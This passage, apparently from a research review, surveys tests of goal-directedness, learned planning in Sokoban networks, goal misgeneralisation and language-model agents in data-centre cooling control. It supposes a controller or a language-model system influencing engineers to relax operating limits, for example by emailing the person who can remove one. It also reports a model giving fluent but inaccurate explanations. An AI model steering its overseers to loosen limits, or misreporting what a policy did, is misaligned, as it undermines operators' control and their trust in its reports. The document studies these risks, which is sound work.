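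An experimenter can run the test by changing one feature of the environment at a time and giving the system an opportunity to learn of the change. If its decision rule changes too, the experimenter makes two further checks, illustrated here by a mouse seeking cheese on ice. The first is to break the link between the mouse's position and whether it gets the cheese. The mouse should then stop adapting to the ice, which would show that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. The second is to ensure that the mouse's choice affects nothing that follows. If its rule still changed whenever someone moved the cheese, the mouse would not be changing it in order to get the cheese.

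The experimenter could test a thermostat by replacing its heater with a cooler. When the room gets cold, the thermostat switches the cooler on and makes the room colder, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues accept that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They treat RL the same way. A finished policy generally fails the test because it does not change when its actions start to have different effects, but the policy together with its training process passes.

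BCOOLER's mismatched sensors make a good test case. It set one chiller to 47°F because that brought the main sensor's reading to its limit of 45°F. Suppose a technician corrects the chiller's own sensor, so that a setting of 47°F now produces a reading of 47°F on the main sensor. If the networks were frozen, they would still predict 45°F, and BCOOLER would keep choosing 47°F until it broke the limit and control passed to the rule-based program. BCOOLER might send different settings as its readings changed, but it would fail the test because the rule connecting readings to settings would be the same.

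The same policy may pass the test if it is retrained daily. New records would pair the 47°F setting with a 47°F reading, and later versions of the networks would learn to predict the breach. This could take a while, because each day adds fewer than 300 examples to the existing ones. Retraining also changes the networks slightly every day for no particular reason. The proofs in *Discovering Agents* assume that an agent never switches between equally good rules without cause, so an experimenter would have to distinguish adaptation from this drift.

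The method could also help show whether retraining might lead a controller to influence its engineers. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar problem in a system that recommends posts. Its designers want to remove any incentive to change users' opinions, so they reward it for the clicks predicted by a model of each user's original opinions. But if that model was trained on past clicks, it may reflect how easily earlier posts swayed people. Changing how easily people are swayed would then change the model, and therefore the policy. To test BCOOLER, an experimenter could simulate a plant and its engineers, vary how readily the engineers relax a limit, retrain the networks, and see whether the controller chooses different settings.

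### Measuring how well a goal predicts actions

Agency may also come in degrees. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, return to Dennett's idea and measure how much better a goal predicts a system's actions than chance does. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a goal expressed as a utility function $U$, it can be written as

$$
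\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\;E_\pi\!\left[\sum_t\left(\ln \pi_\beta(D_t\mid S_t)-\ln\frac{1}{n_t}\right)\right]
$$

where $D_t$ is the action that the policy $\pi$ takes in situation $S_t$, and $n_t$ is the number of actions available. The term $\pi_\beta$ is a prediction of what a system pursuing $U$ would do, and $\beta$ represents its competence. For a single decision,

$$
\pi_\beta(d\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta E[U\mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'}e^{\beta E[U\mid d',s]}}
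$$

At $\beta=0$ this predicts random choices, and as $\beta$ grows it gives the best action a higher probability. The formula uses whichever $\beta$ fits the behaviour best, so a system that often misses the best action can still get a positive score. Among all the predictions with a given level of success, $\pi_\beta$ is the most random, so it assumes nothing else about the system.

Take a thermostat with two actions, on and off, in a room that is too cold half the time and too warm the other half. Let the utility be 1 if the command moves the room towards the setpoint and 0 if it moves the room away. If the thermostat gives the right command with probability $q$ in each situation, the best prediction is also right with probability $q$, and

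$$
\text{MEG}=\ln 2+q\ln q+(1-q)\ln(1-q)
$$

| Thermostat | $q$ | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1 | 0.69 |
| Right 90 per cent of the time | 0.9 | 0.37 |
| Ignores the temperature | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wired backwards | 0 | 0.69 |

A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. The thermostat wired backwards scores as highly as the perfect one because the goal predicts its commands just as well when $\beta$ is negative. MacDermott and colleagues note this and say that anyone who dislikes it could give such policies a negative score.

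An ordinary thermostat can therefore reach the maximum score for its task and remain harmless, so the score does not measure danger. MacDermott and colleagues describe it as the amount of evidence that a policy is goal-directed rather than random. Larger decision problems allow more evidence and so higher scores. If BCOOLER always chose the candidate it predicted to be best out of 100,000, its score for that prediction would be about 11.5 nats per choice, compared with the thermostat's 0.69. Most of the difference comes from the number of options.

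Success at an easy task is weaker evidence that a policy was aiming for the goal, because many more policies do well at it. In one experiment, a simulated agent crossed a small grid to reach a goal next to a cliff. The optimal policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square, but between 17 and 21 when the goal covered two to four squares.

The score also depends on which situations occur. In a house that is too cold 90 per cent of the time, a thermostat stuck on gives the right command 90 per cent of the time, and scores the same 0.37 as a working thermostat that errs one time in ten. A few warm days would reveal the fault, but reversing the heater, as Kenton and colleagues suggest, would not, because a working thermostat would fail that test too. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only the situations in which someone observed the system, and say that running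 it on deliberately altered situations might help.

A formal test must also specify which outcomes the goal may refer to. If the goal can refer to the system's own actions, any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score. Shah's utility function, under which any behaviour is ideal, has this problem. MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by considering only goals about variables other than the actions, such as the room's temperature.

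They also prove that the score is zero for anything a system cannot affect. BCOOLER would therefore score zero for a goal of acquiring more chillers, whatever its networks had learned. Another theorem applies to a controller that affects next week's energy use only through the state of the plant tomorrow. If the controller is goal-directed towards next week's energy use, it must be at least as goal-directed towards some goal about tomorrow's state, so a tester would not need to wait a week to find evidence. The records from BCOOLER's trials would not be enough to calculate its score, because the calculation requires running other policies in the same environment.

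### Classifiers and language models

For large networks, the MEG calculation may take too much computing power. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose training a classifier to recognise goal-directed policies from examples. They generate some policies at random and others by inventing a random reward function and finding a policy that does well on it. If $c$ is the classifier's probability that a new policy came from the reward-based group, its goal-directedness is

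$$
G=\frac{c}{1-c}
$$

when the two groups are the same size. A policy with $c=0.8$ would score 4. In other versions, the invented reward functions reward only a few states, so that a good policy has to look further ahead.

Xu and Rivera tested the method on 10,000 small environments with ten states and four actions each. The most useful feature for the classifier was whether a policy stayed in the same state forever. Policies that it rated as more goal-directed did this less and moved through states with more options, which fits the power-seeking theorem of Turner and colleagues. This agreement is not very surprising, since both results concern policies that are optimal for random rewards.

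Xu and Rivera then tried a version of this on LLaMA-2-7B, Meta's language model. They trained some copies to predict every token (a word or part of a word) in solutions to maths problems, and others to predict only one randomly chosen token, which was meant to resemble a rare reward. A classifier using the models' internal activity could tell the two groups apart, and it placed models trained on ten tokens in between, even when the models had trained on a different set of maths problems. Xu and Rivera call this preliminary evidence that such classifiers generalise. But it shows only that the classifier can detect how a model was trained, and predicting one token instead of many does not obviously make a model more goal-directed.

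Both this method and MEG tend to confuse having a goal with being good at achieving it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by measuring how fully a model uses the abilities it has. Their formula is

$$
\text{GD}=\frac{E[R_\pi]-E[R_{\text{random}}]}{E[R_{\text{capable}}]-E[R_{\text{random}}]}
$$

where $R_\pi$ is the model's result on a task, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the result of acting at random, and $R_{\text{capable}}$ is the result that the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose the task is to build a tall tower from two blocks. If random choices give 15 cm on average, the model's abilities would allow 17 cm, and its actual towers average 16.5 cm, it scores 0.75.

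The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and a model could measure them as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10 per cent. Everitt and colleagues first asked each model to estimate the height of a single block. They then used its errors to simulate how tall a tower it could build if it measured just as carefully. In other tasks, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes while the program replaced a fifth of their actions with random ones and interrupted them with passages from Wikipedia.

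Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and found that most did not make full use of their abilities. All eight took fewer measurements when estimating block heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but did not. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, and the small gap between their scores and a full score could have been due to chance.

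The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task. Telling one model to "really go for it" improved its results slightly, but they still fell short of what its abilities allowed. Everitt and colleagues see the consistent order as evidence that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. However, all the tasks involved stacking blocks, and the scores are probably out of date because developers have since released much more capable models. A model may also have stopped measuring because its earlier training favoured short answers. In that case it was pursuing another aim, and the test measures only pursuit of the aim in the instructions.

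By this formula, a working thermostat would score 1 because it uses every ability it has. It would therefore count as at least as goal-directed as every language model in the study.

### Why the verdicts differ

| Test | Thermostat | BCOOLER with frozen networks | BCOOLER with daily retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | Close to even | Probably an agent | Probably an agent |
| Kenton and colleagues | Not an agent | Not an agent | May be an agent |
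| MacDermott and colleagues | Up to 0.69 nats, the maximum for its task | High for predicted energy use | High for predicted energy use |

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as part of the system. Kenton and colleagues classify BCOOLER differently when they include its training program, and the thermostat differently when they include its designers, although neither choice affects what the equipment does today. The tests also cover different situations. MacDermott and colleagues would measure a thermostat in an ordinary house, where its commands fit its goal perfectly, but they would not fit perfectly if someone had replaced the heater with a cooler.

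Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no test of this kind can be objective. One of their reasons is that a goal can always be made more specific. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece or any piece, and may want it now or later. BCOOLER has the same ambiguity. Its goal could be to reduce the plant's energy use or to reduce the energy meter's reading, and in normal operation either goal would lead to the same settings. Tampering with the meter would distinguish the two, but someone would have to think of both goals before designing that test.

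They also object that most tests assume a single agent in an environment that does not react to it. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each mouse's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes too large. This problem matters less for a chiller plant than for a system that negotiates with people. Looking inside the network may not avoid these difficulties. Rajcic and Søgaard found that a classifier could not tell from the weights of up to 1,000 small networks which of two tasks each had learned, though they admit that their choice of classifier may have been to blame.

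Some of their other examples are weaker. They claim that a mouse in a maze without cheese would count as pursuing cheese, because every path is equally good. But MEG gives that mouse a score of zero, as they partly concede.

Rajcic and Søgaard also argue more broadly that Dennett's view does not allow for objective measurement. If attributing a goal is justified whenever it helps someone to predict a system, then several attributions can be justified at once, and a score describes how well a particular model fits the system. They are right about this, but the scores are not arbitrary, because anyone who uses the same utility function and the same set of equally frequent states will get 0.37 for the thermostat that is right 90 per cent of the time. The tests cannot provide a single answer to whether a thermostat or BCOOLER is "really" an agent.

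Rajcic and Søgaard would rather observe systems in realistic simulations than try to detect their goals. For BCOOLER, an experimenter could add a thirteenth output that lifts one of the operators' limits, retrain the networks in the simulator, and record when the controller uses that output. By varying how much energy it takes to lift the limit and how soon the savings arrive, the experimenter could see whether the controller lifts it only when the savings exceed that energy within 15 minutes. The result would apply to a controller with the added output, which the real plant's controller does not have.

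## Experiments on what trained policies contain

BCOOLER searches because engineers wrote a search program for it. The network that Zhan and colleagues installed in a Chinese data centre has no such program and turns readings straight into settings. It might still have learned to plan, because training changes a network in ways that raise its score, and searching might do so. Researchers have looked for learned planning and goals in puzzles and simple video games, where they can train many policies and then examine or alter the networks.

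### Learned internal optimisers

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave the hypothesis its usual form. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally for outputs, plans or policies that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its inventor did the searching for a good design. A training algorithm is an optimiser. If the network it produces is one too, they call it a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta").

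The network's objective might differ from the one used in training. For example, a policy trained to find doors in mazes where every door is red might learn to search for red things instead.

Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to show when training would favour a learned search. Suppose a policy has to cope with $N$ situations, each of which needs its own solution. Training can prepare an answer to each, or it can build a search that finds the answer when the situation arises. Let $P$ be the total effort available in training, $x$ the amount of searching the policy does at run time, and $f(x)$ the training effort needed to build a search of that strength. The effort that goes into each situation is then

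$$
\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x
$$

Suppose building the search takes 50 units of training effort for each unit of searching, so that $f(x)=50x$. Each extra unit of search then takes $50/N$ units away from the prepared answers, where $N$ is the number of situations, so search is worth learning only if $N$ is greater than 50. Nobody knows what $f$ looks like for a real network, but the model explains why training would not favour search in noughts and crosses, which a few rules can play perfectly, but might in chess.

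Memory makes it easier for a network to search, because it can store intermediate results, whereas a penalty on computing time discourages search. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that restricting each system to a narrow task, as Drexler recommends, could make mesa-optimisers less likely. Designers can also write the search by hand and use the network only to supply the scores. BCOOLER works roughly this way, so a learned search inside its networks would add little.

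### A network that plans in Sokoban

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that producing a mesa-optimiser with the methods of the day would probably require an artificial set-up. The best evidence since then comes from a type of network that other researchers introduced that same year to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one stands on a target. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve.

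Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained such a network for 250 million steps on an 8×8 grid with four boxes and four targets. The training was model-free, and the network had no built-in search procedure. Its three layers each have a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square. The layers run three times before each move.

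Earlier researchers had found that networks of this type solve more levels when given extra time before the first move. That suggests planning, but a complicated set of rules of thumb might also benefit from extra time. Bush and colleagues therefore looked inside the network for plans for future moves, signs that it evaluated those plans by their consequences, and evidence that the plans affected its actions.

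The researchers looked for the plans using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which a box would next leave it. Either probe could also predict "never". The probes used only the network's 32 numbers for that square, yet they performed far better than similar probes given the board itself. The predictions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

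A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also tried changing the network's plans. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player to reach the boxes, and another 200 with a short and a long route for moving a box to its target. Without intervention, the network took the short route. The researchers then altered its memory by adding the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as successful if the network solved the level by the long route.

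| Layer altered | Player took the long route (%) | Same, with random patterns (%) | Box took the long route (%) | Same, with random patterns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 34 | 56 | 32 |
| 2 | 90 | 30 | 73 | 31 |
| 3 | 99 | 28 | 81 | 4 |

The results for random patterns varied widely, but the patterns from the probes clearly worked better. This is much stronger evidence of planning than good play alone, because changing the plan changed the moves to match.

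The plans also improved with time. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for the first five steps, the arrows predicted what it would later do steadily better. During training, the network began to benefit from extra time at about the point when the plans became readable. In the examples the researchers drew, the network extended several routes at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and replaced those that turned out to be blocked. This resembles parallel bidirectional search, a known and efficient method, although the comparison is based only on reading examples.

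Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) support the finding in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. In a similar network, they found a plan that predicted the network's actions about 50 steps ahead. They also found that the player sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave the network more time to compute, and that training encouraged this.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of the method from the network's weights. Some channels in the memory, each holding one number per square, represent movement in a particular direction. Erasing what 59 of these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the rate of solved levels by 58 per cent, while doing the same to the 37 channels without this role cut it by about 10 per cent. The number of channels erased does not fully explain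 the difference, because erasing a random 37 of the 59 still cut the rate by 41 per cent.

The network extends a route using weights that encode which square a move leads to. It learned these weights in training, and they amount to part of a world model. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it. If two routes for the same box compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues used their understanding of this mechanism to make the network solve a 40×40 level, although it had trained only on 10×10 boards. They did this by strengthening the weights that extend routes. They found the same components in four other networks they had trained separately.

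Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimisers exist and that this network is one. The claim is reasonable, but it depends on how strictly one reads the requirement that the system represent an objective internally. The values in the channels work rather like estimates of how good each push is, but they don't include the small penalty that training imposed for every step. The network still tends to choose short routes, because a short route joins up sooner and then suppresses the alternatives. So part of the network's apparent goal is a by-product of how it searches.

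A policy trained on one narrow task, with no search program and no model of its environment, can learn to plan. It is unclear how common this is. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a different type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they say it is an open question whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong target

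In other experiments, researchers infer a policy's goals from its behaviour after changing something that stayed constant in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something that earns little reward. One of its tests was the CoinRun experiment that Krakovna and Kramar used as an example. The policy trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, with the coin always next to the wall at the right-hand end. When it later ran past the relocated coin to the end of a level, it still avoided enemies and obstacles.

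The policy reached the end of levels it had never seen, with different obstacles each time, whereas a policy that had merely failed to generalise would have got stuck or died. This behaviour fits a goal-directed agent, which finds new ways to reach the same goal, but it also fits a much simpler account. The policy may have learned to move right and jump when something is in the way, much as a thermostat turns on the heating when the room is cold. By following a rule like that, it could reach the end of almost any level without representing the end at all.

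In one relevant test, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the policy reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right, so it was evidently not aiming for the wall. The network's estimate of future reward, which training uses to improve the policy, was highest just before the wall and hardly changed when the coin was removed from view. So the part of the network that estimated reward and the part that chose moves had learned different substitutes for the coin. This makes it hard to name a single goal that the policy had, and it fits the simple rule rather well.

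Their maze experiments are harder to explain that way. In one, a policy trained to find cheese that was always in the top right corner still went there after the researchers moved the cheese. Moving up and right would not be enough to reach the corner, because a route through a maze often leads away from it first. In another maze, a policy trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it had learned more about the colour than the shape.

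The experiment closest to resource-seeking involved keys and chests. The policy earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up a key was always useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the policy went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It sometimes got stuck moving toward the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys it already had.

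The agent kept collecting keys after it had enough to open the chests, probably because training had strengthened key-collecting directly. If it had wanted keys as a means to opening chests, it would have stopped, because collecting more only delayed the reward. Its behaviour therefore isn't the kind that Bostrom's thesis describes. A controller could similarly acquire a habit of gathering something useful without reasoning about its use.

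Langosco and colleagues also applied the agents-and-devices test of Orseau and colleagues to movements on a grid. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced the paths that led efficiently to the wrong square, compared with 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered at random. However, a program had generated these paths to imitate the different kinds of failure, so the result supports the definition of goal misgeneralisation more than any claim about the CoinRun policy. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

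### Newer results on learned goals

More varied training reduces the problem. In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that a policy trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected them anywhere.

Even policies trained in the original way pick up the coin slightly more often than they would if they could not see it. They may have learned a little about coins. A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), reports a 3.63 per cent advantage in its own standard policy and suggests that the policy may instead be good at staying alive and not getting stuck.

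Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare exceptions may not be enough to rule out a policy that always goes to the cheese's usual corner. If scores run from 0 to 1 and only one training level in a thousand has the cheese elsewhere, this policy loses at most 0.001 on average. Training that stops once a policy is within 0.001 of the best possible score may therefore end with this policy.

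Their remedy is to keep choosing training levels where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible score. A policy that ignores the cheese does worst when the cheese is elsewhere, so training includes more and more of those levels. They prove that an idealised version of this method prevents goal misgeneralisation within the set of levels available for training. In their experiments, existing versions did better than ordinary training but still sometimes failed.

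The proof assumes that the revealing situations are available for training and that the reward is correct in them. A chiller plant may satisfy neither condition. Engineers cannot create every rare fault in a working building, and a faulty energy meter would make the reward wrong.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, examined learned goals on a larger scale. They trained 108 policies to reach a coloured shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Most then had a second round of training with a different shape or colour. Afterwards each policy faced 276 pairs of objects, a hundred times each, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first. They gave every object a score $s$ for each policy, and predicted the choice between A and B by

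$$
P(\text{A before B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}
$$

A single list of scores cannot represent circular preferences like those of the man who pays to swap tea, coffee and cocoa. The scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of pairs not used to calculate them. Training did not require this consistency, because each level had only one object worth reaching.

A policy trained on one object and then another still tended to favour features of the first, and reversing the order of training could change its preferences considerably. Brown and Young could predict much of this from the training history, using a model with only a few variables. A policy retrained for a new plant may therefore keep some of what it learned at the old one.

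Consistent preferences are evidence of something like a goal, but again there is a simpler possible explanation. A network that responded strongly to crosses and weakly to rings would produce the same orderly scores, even if it didn't represent any outcome as a goal. Behaviour in new levels can show what a policy tends to approach, but the Sokoban experiments could show more because the researchers found the policy's plan and changed it.

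### A short-sighted learner that invests in the future

All these policies had objectives that covered a whole level. BCOOLER's objective covers only 15 minutes, which by the earlier calculation leaves little time for an investment to produce a benefit. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether a short horizon keeps a learner from influencing its own future.

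They used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a whole point. A learner that optimizes only the current reward ($\gamma=0$) should therefore always defect, and it nearly always did when trained with an ordinary policy-gradient method.

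The researchers then added an outer training loop called population-based training. Several learners played separate copies of the game. At regular intervals, a program replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly changed how fast each one learned. Each learner's own objective still had $\gamma=0$, but many of them now cooperated. The program ranked learners by their reward on the last step of each interval. A learner that had been cooperating scored 0 on that step, while one that had been defecting scored −½, so the program copied the cooperators. The effect was stronger with more learners and shorter intervals.

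Krueger and colleagues also found cooperation without an outer loop when they used Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from the rewards that follow it, again with $\gamma=0$. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Because it tended to repeat its last move, it mostly cooperated just after it had already cooperated, when rewards were higher. Its input did not include its previous move, so its value estimate for cooperating included a benefit that the previous move had produced.

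A similar pattern appeared in a simulated news service, where the recommender's task was only to predict the next click and reading about a topic made users more interested in it. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier actions, largely solved the problem in the prisoner's dilemma but did not work well in the news simulation.

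### A controller retrained on its own data

BCOOLER shares one important condition with these experiments but lacks several others. Its settings affect the plant, and so affect the data used for the next day's training.

The most important thing missing from the published account of BCOOLER is selection by later results. BCOOLER's makers retrain ten networks daily and average their predictions, but the account describes no program that copies the networks whose buildings saved the most energy. Training scores each network on how well it predicts, not on how much energy the plant saves. If a network's predictions happened to lead engineers to relax a limit, and the plant then used less energy, the daily retraining would not favour that network for it.

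The learner in the prisoner's dilemma also could not observe its situation, whereas BCOOLER has 50 sensor readings. If last night's settings left the water cooler, a sensor will probably show it, and the networks can attribute the saving to cooler water instead of to the current settings. But sensors don't measure everything. Suppose that running the cooling towers hard all night also cools a building's concrete, which reduces the load in the morning. If the controller kept the towers running hard, its records would pair that setting with low energy use, and the networks might overestimate how much energy the setting saves. The controller could then keep using a setting that saved energy over many hours, although its search covered only the next 15 minutes, but it could just as easily keep using a wasteful one. BCOOLER's occasional exploration should help to correct such errors, but the Q-learning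 runs also included random moves, and three of the five still went wrong.

Engineers could select for long-term effects without intending to. If they compared several versions of a controller over a season and kept the one with the lowest energy bills, they would be selecting for effects that lasted far longer than 15 minutes. This selection would probably be weak with only a few versions and months between choices. It could be much stronger if a company ran controllers in a thousand buildings and a program copied the most successful networks to the other buildings every week. Any network that had somehow caused its operators to loosen a limit would then spread, even though each controller's objective covered only the next 15 minutes. A controller's short horizon is therefore a safeguard only if controllers are also chosen on short-term results alone, or if they have no way to affect their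 limits.

### Planning without wider aims

An engineer cannot rule out planning just because a policy had one task and no search program, as the Sokoban network shows. Planning still seems less likely in controllers for air-cooling units and fans than in Sokoban, because choosing an airflow for the present conditions seldom requires a long sequence of irreversible moves. It would help more in a network with a memory, trained in a simulator on many different plants and on problems that take hours to resolve. The developers of such a network could look for plans with probes like those of Bush and colleagues, if they had some idea of what the plans would be about.

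Planning does not by itself give a policy an aim outside its task either. The Sokoban network plans moves and pushes on the squares of a board. It pursues these plans flexibly, but training gave it no means of representing anything else it might pursue, such as more computing power. The policies that pursued the wrong target also stayed within their games, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the games contained nothing outside the task to pursue and a policy with wider aims could not have shown them.

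## Reports on language-model agents in control work

The Sokoban network could plan only on its board, whereas a large language model learns from a wide range of text and so can write about energy bills, purchase orders and the engineers who run a plant. Engineers have begun to use such models in cooling control to explain or tune a controller, to write or select the policy that the plant runs, or to issue the setpoints directly, sometimes with software tools and a memory of earlier attempts.

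The controller itself may hardly change along the way. If engineers added a language model that wrote a daily summary of BCOOLER's choices, the plant would run exactly as before. If they then let the model edit BCOOLER's 59 limits whenever a facility manager complained, the model would influence which settings BCOOLER could choose, but each search would still cover twelve settings and 15 minutes. If they also told the model to cut the building's annual energy bill, and let it keep notes on what it had tried, email staff and order repairs, BCOOLER would still run the same code, but a larger system would be using it as one of several ways to meet a year-long goal. In the earlier calculation, removing an operator's limit produced a net saving after a little over four hours. Removing it would therefore serve the larger system's objective, and the system could email the person able to remove it.

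### Explaining and copying a controller

*LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as both commentators and controllers in a simulation of the liquid cooling at Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Coolant carries heat away from groups of servers, and cooling towers release that heat outdoors. The controllers set the coolant's temperature and flow, the opening of each valve, and the temperature of the water returning from the towers.

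As a commentator, the language model received the temperatures and heat loads of three server groups and the settings an RL policy had chosen, then wrote a paragraph explaining the choice. In one example, it said the policy had let the coolant run warmer to save energy because the temperatures were tolerable. But two of the three temperatures were above 40°C, the top of the range the researchers treated as ideal. The model also claimed social benefits, although the policy's reward had nothing to do with them. An expert reviewer accepted the explanation of the coolant temperature but complained that the model had not accounted for the other settings. Such explanations are guesses about the policy, and their fluency is not evidence that they are right.

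Naug and colleagues first compared RL with a rule-based program adapted from an industry guideline. The program raises the coolant setpoint by 0.1°C when no servers need more cooling, and lowers it by 0.3°C per request when enough of them do. Some of the results, for a simulated site with two towers and five cabinets, were:

| Controller | Time within 20–40°C (%) | Average tower power (kW) |
|---|---|---|
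| Rule-based program | 76.9 | 237 |
| RL for the towers only | 79.2 | 246 |
| RL for the cabinets, without the valves | 64.9 | 218 |
| Best RL design, for towers and cabinets | 95.6 | 207 |

The best design used 13 per cent less tower power and kept server temperatures within range far more often, but RL did not always improve results. Using RL to control only the towers increased their power use, and using it without controlling the valves let server temperatures leave the range more often. On every larger simulated site, the best design kept temperatures in range more often than the rules did, although on one it used about 2 per cent more tower power.

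The researchers then recorded the RL policies' actions and trained language models to reproduce them. They report that the resulting controllers beat the rule-based program, language models that had seen only a few examples, and the RL policies themselves. The best controller, a version of Alibaba's Qwen model, had the lowest average server temperature and tower power. It is surprising that the copies beat the original policies, because they were trained to match the policies' actions and not to get good results. When the same team copied the tower policy into a decision tree, a branching list of simple rules, the copy earned about 7 per cent less reward than the original. The language-model result therefore needs repeating elsewhere. A low average temperature also doesn't show that the servers spent more time within range.

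Copying a control policy's actions also limits what the language model adds. The tower policy had only 9,610 adjustable numbers, and the cabinet policy used a discount factor of 0.80, which gives a reward ten steps ahead about 11 per cent of the weight of an immediate one. A language model that reproduced those actions would act like a short-sighted controller, even if it could also write about subjects such as climate policy.

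Naug and colleagues also describe a larger design in which several language-model programs share a message system. One issues the control actions, others monitor the equipment and one another, and a "configuration agent" manages the control parameters and the language models' settings. These programs do much more than comment on the control work, because one could change how another operates. The design resembles the combination of bounded services that Drexler warned could unintentionally become an agent, though nothing in the results suggests that this one did.

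### Writing a policy or issuing the settings

A language model can also be used before the controller starts. *DCoPilot* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a system in which operators state an aim in ordinary language, such as using less cooling power while keeping a room within its temperature limits. The language model writes several reward functions as computer code. A training program tries each one under the lightest and heaviest heat loads and the strictest and loosest limits, and the language model uses the results to revise the best ones. Reinforcement learning then produces policies for many combinations of load and limits. Finally, a second network learns from these policies to output the weights of a new policy when someone adds servers or changes a limit.

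Once the policy is running, the language model no longer affects its choices. The policy receives readings and returns settings, much like the network that Zhan and colleagues installed. But because the training program ranks reward functions by the results of whole runs, it can select for effects that arrive later than any single reward, as the outer loop did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Li and colleagues' simulations had no operators to influence, so this selection could only affect how well the policies cooled the room.

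Li and colleagues compared their system with three other uses of a language model, across five groups of tasks. The figures show how far temperatures strayed outside the limits on average:

| What the language model did | Average violation (°C) |
|---|---|
| Wrote code for a conventional feedback controller | 0.05–0.36 |
| Issued every setting itself | 3.13–5.90 |
| Wrote a reward for a policy trained on one task | 0.99–8.78 |
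| Wrote a reward for the full DCoPilot system | 0.01–0.19 |

The language model that issued settings itself did well when only the temperature limits changed, with an average error of 0.33°C. When the researchers added servers, the error rose to 7.24°C, and with 140 servers or more the model broke the limits all the time. It relied on examples of past operation, none of which resembled a room with that many servers. It also scored slightly better than DCoPilot on power use in all four groups of tasks that measured it, which would look like an advantage to anyone who didn't check the temperatures.

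These were failures at cooling, and they are a poor guide to what a language model could do in the same role now, because Li and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model that was several generations old by 2026.

### Results from working plants

*LC-Opt* and *DCoPilot* report simulations. Naug and colleagues propose testing their controllers next on a small physical rig, and then in a data centre where the software would log its decisions without carrying them out. A controller would run a non-critical part of the cooling, under supervision, only after those tests.

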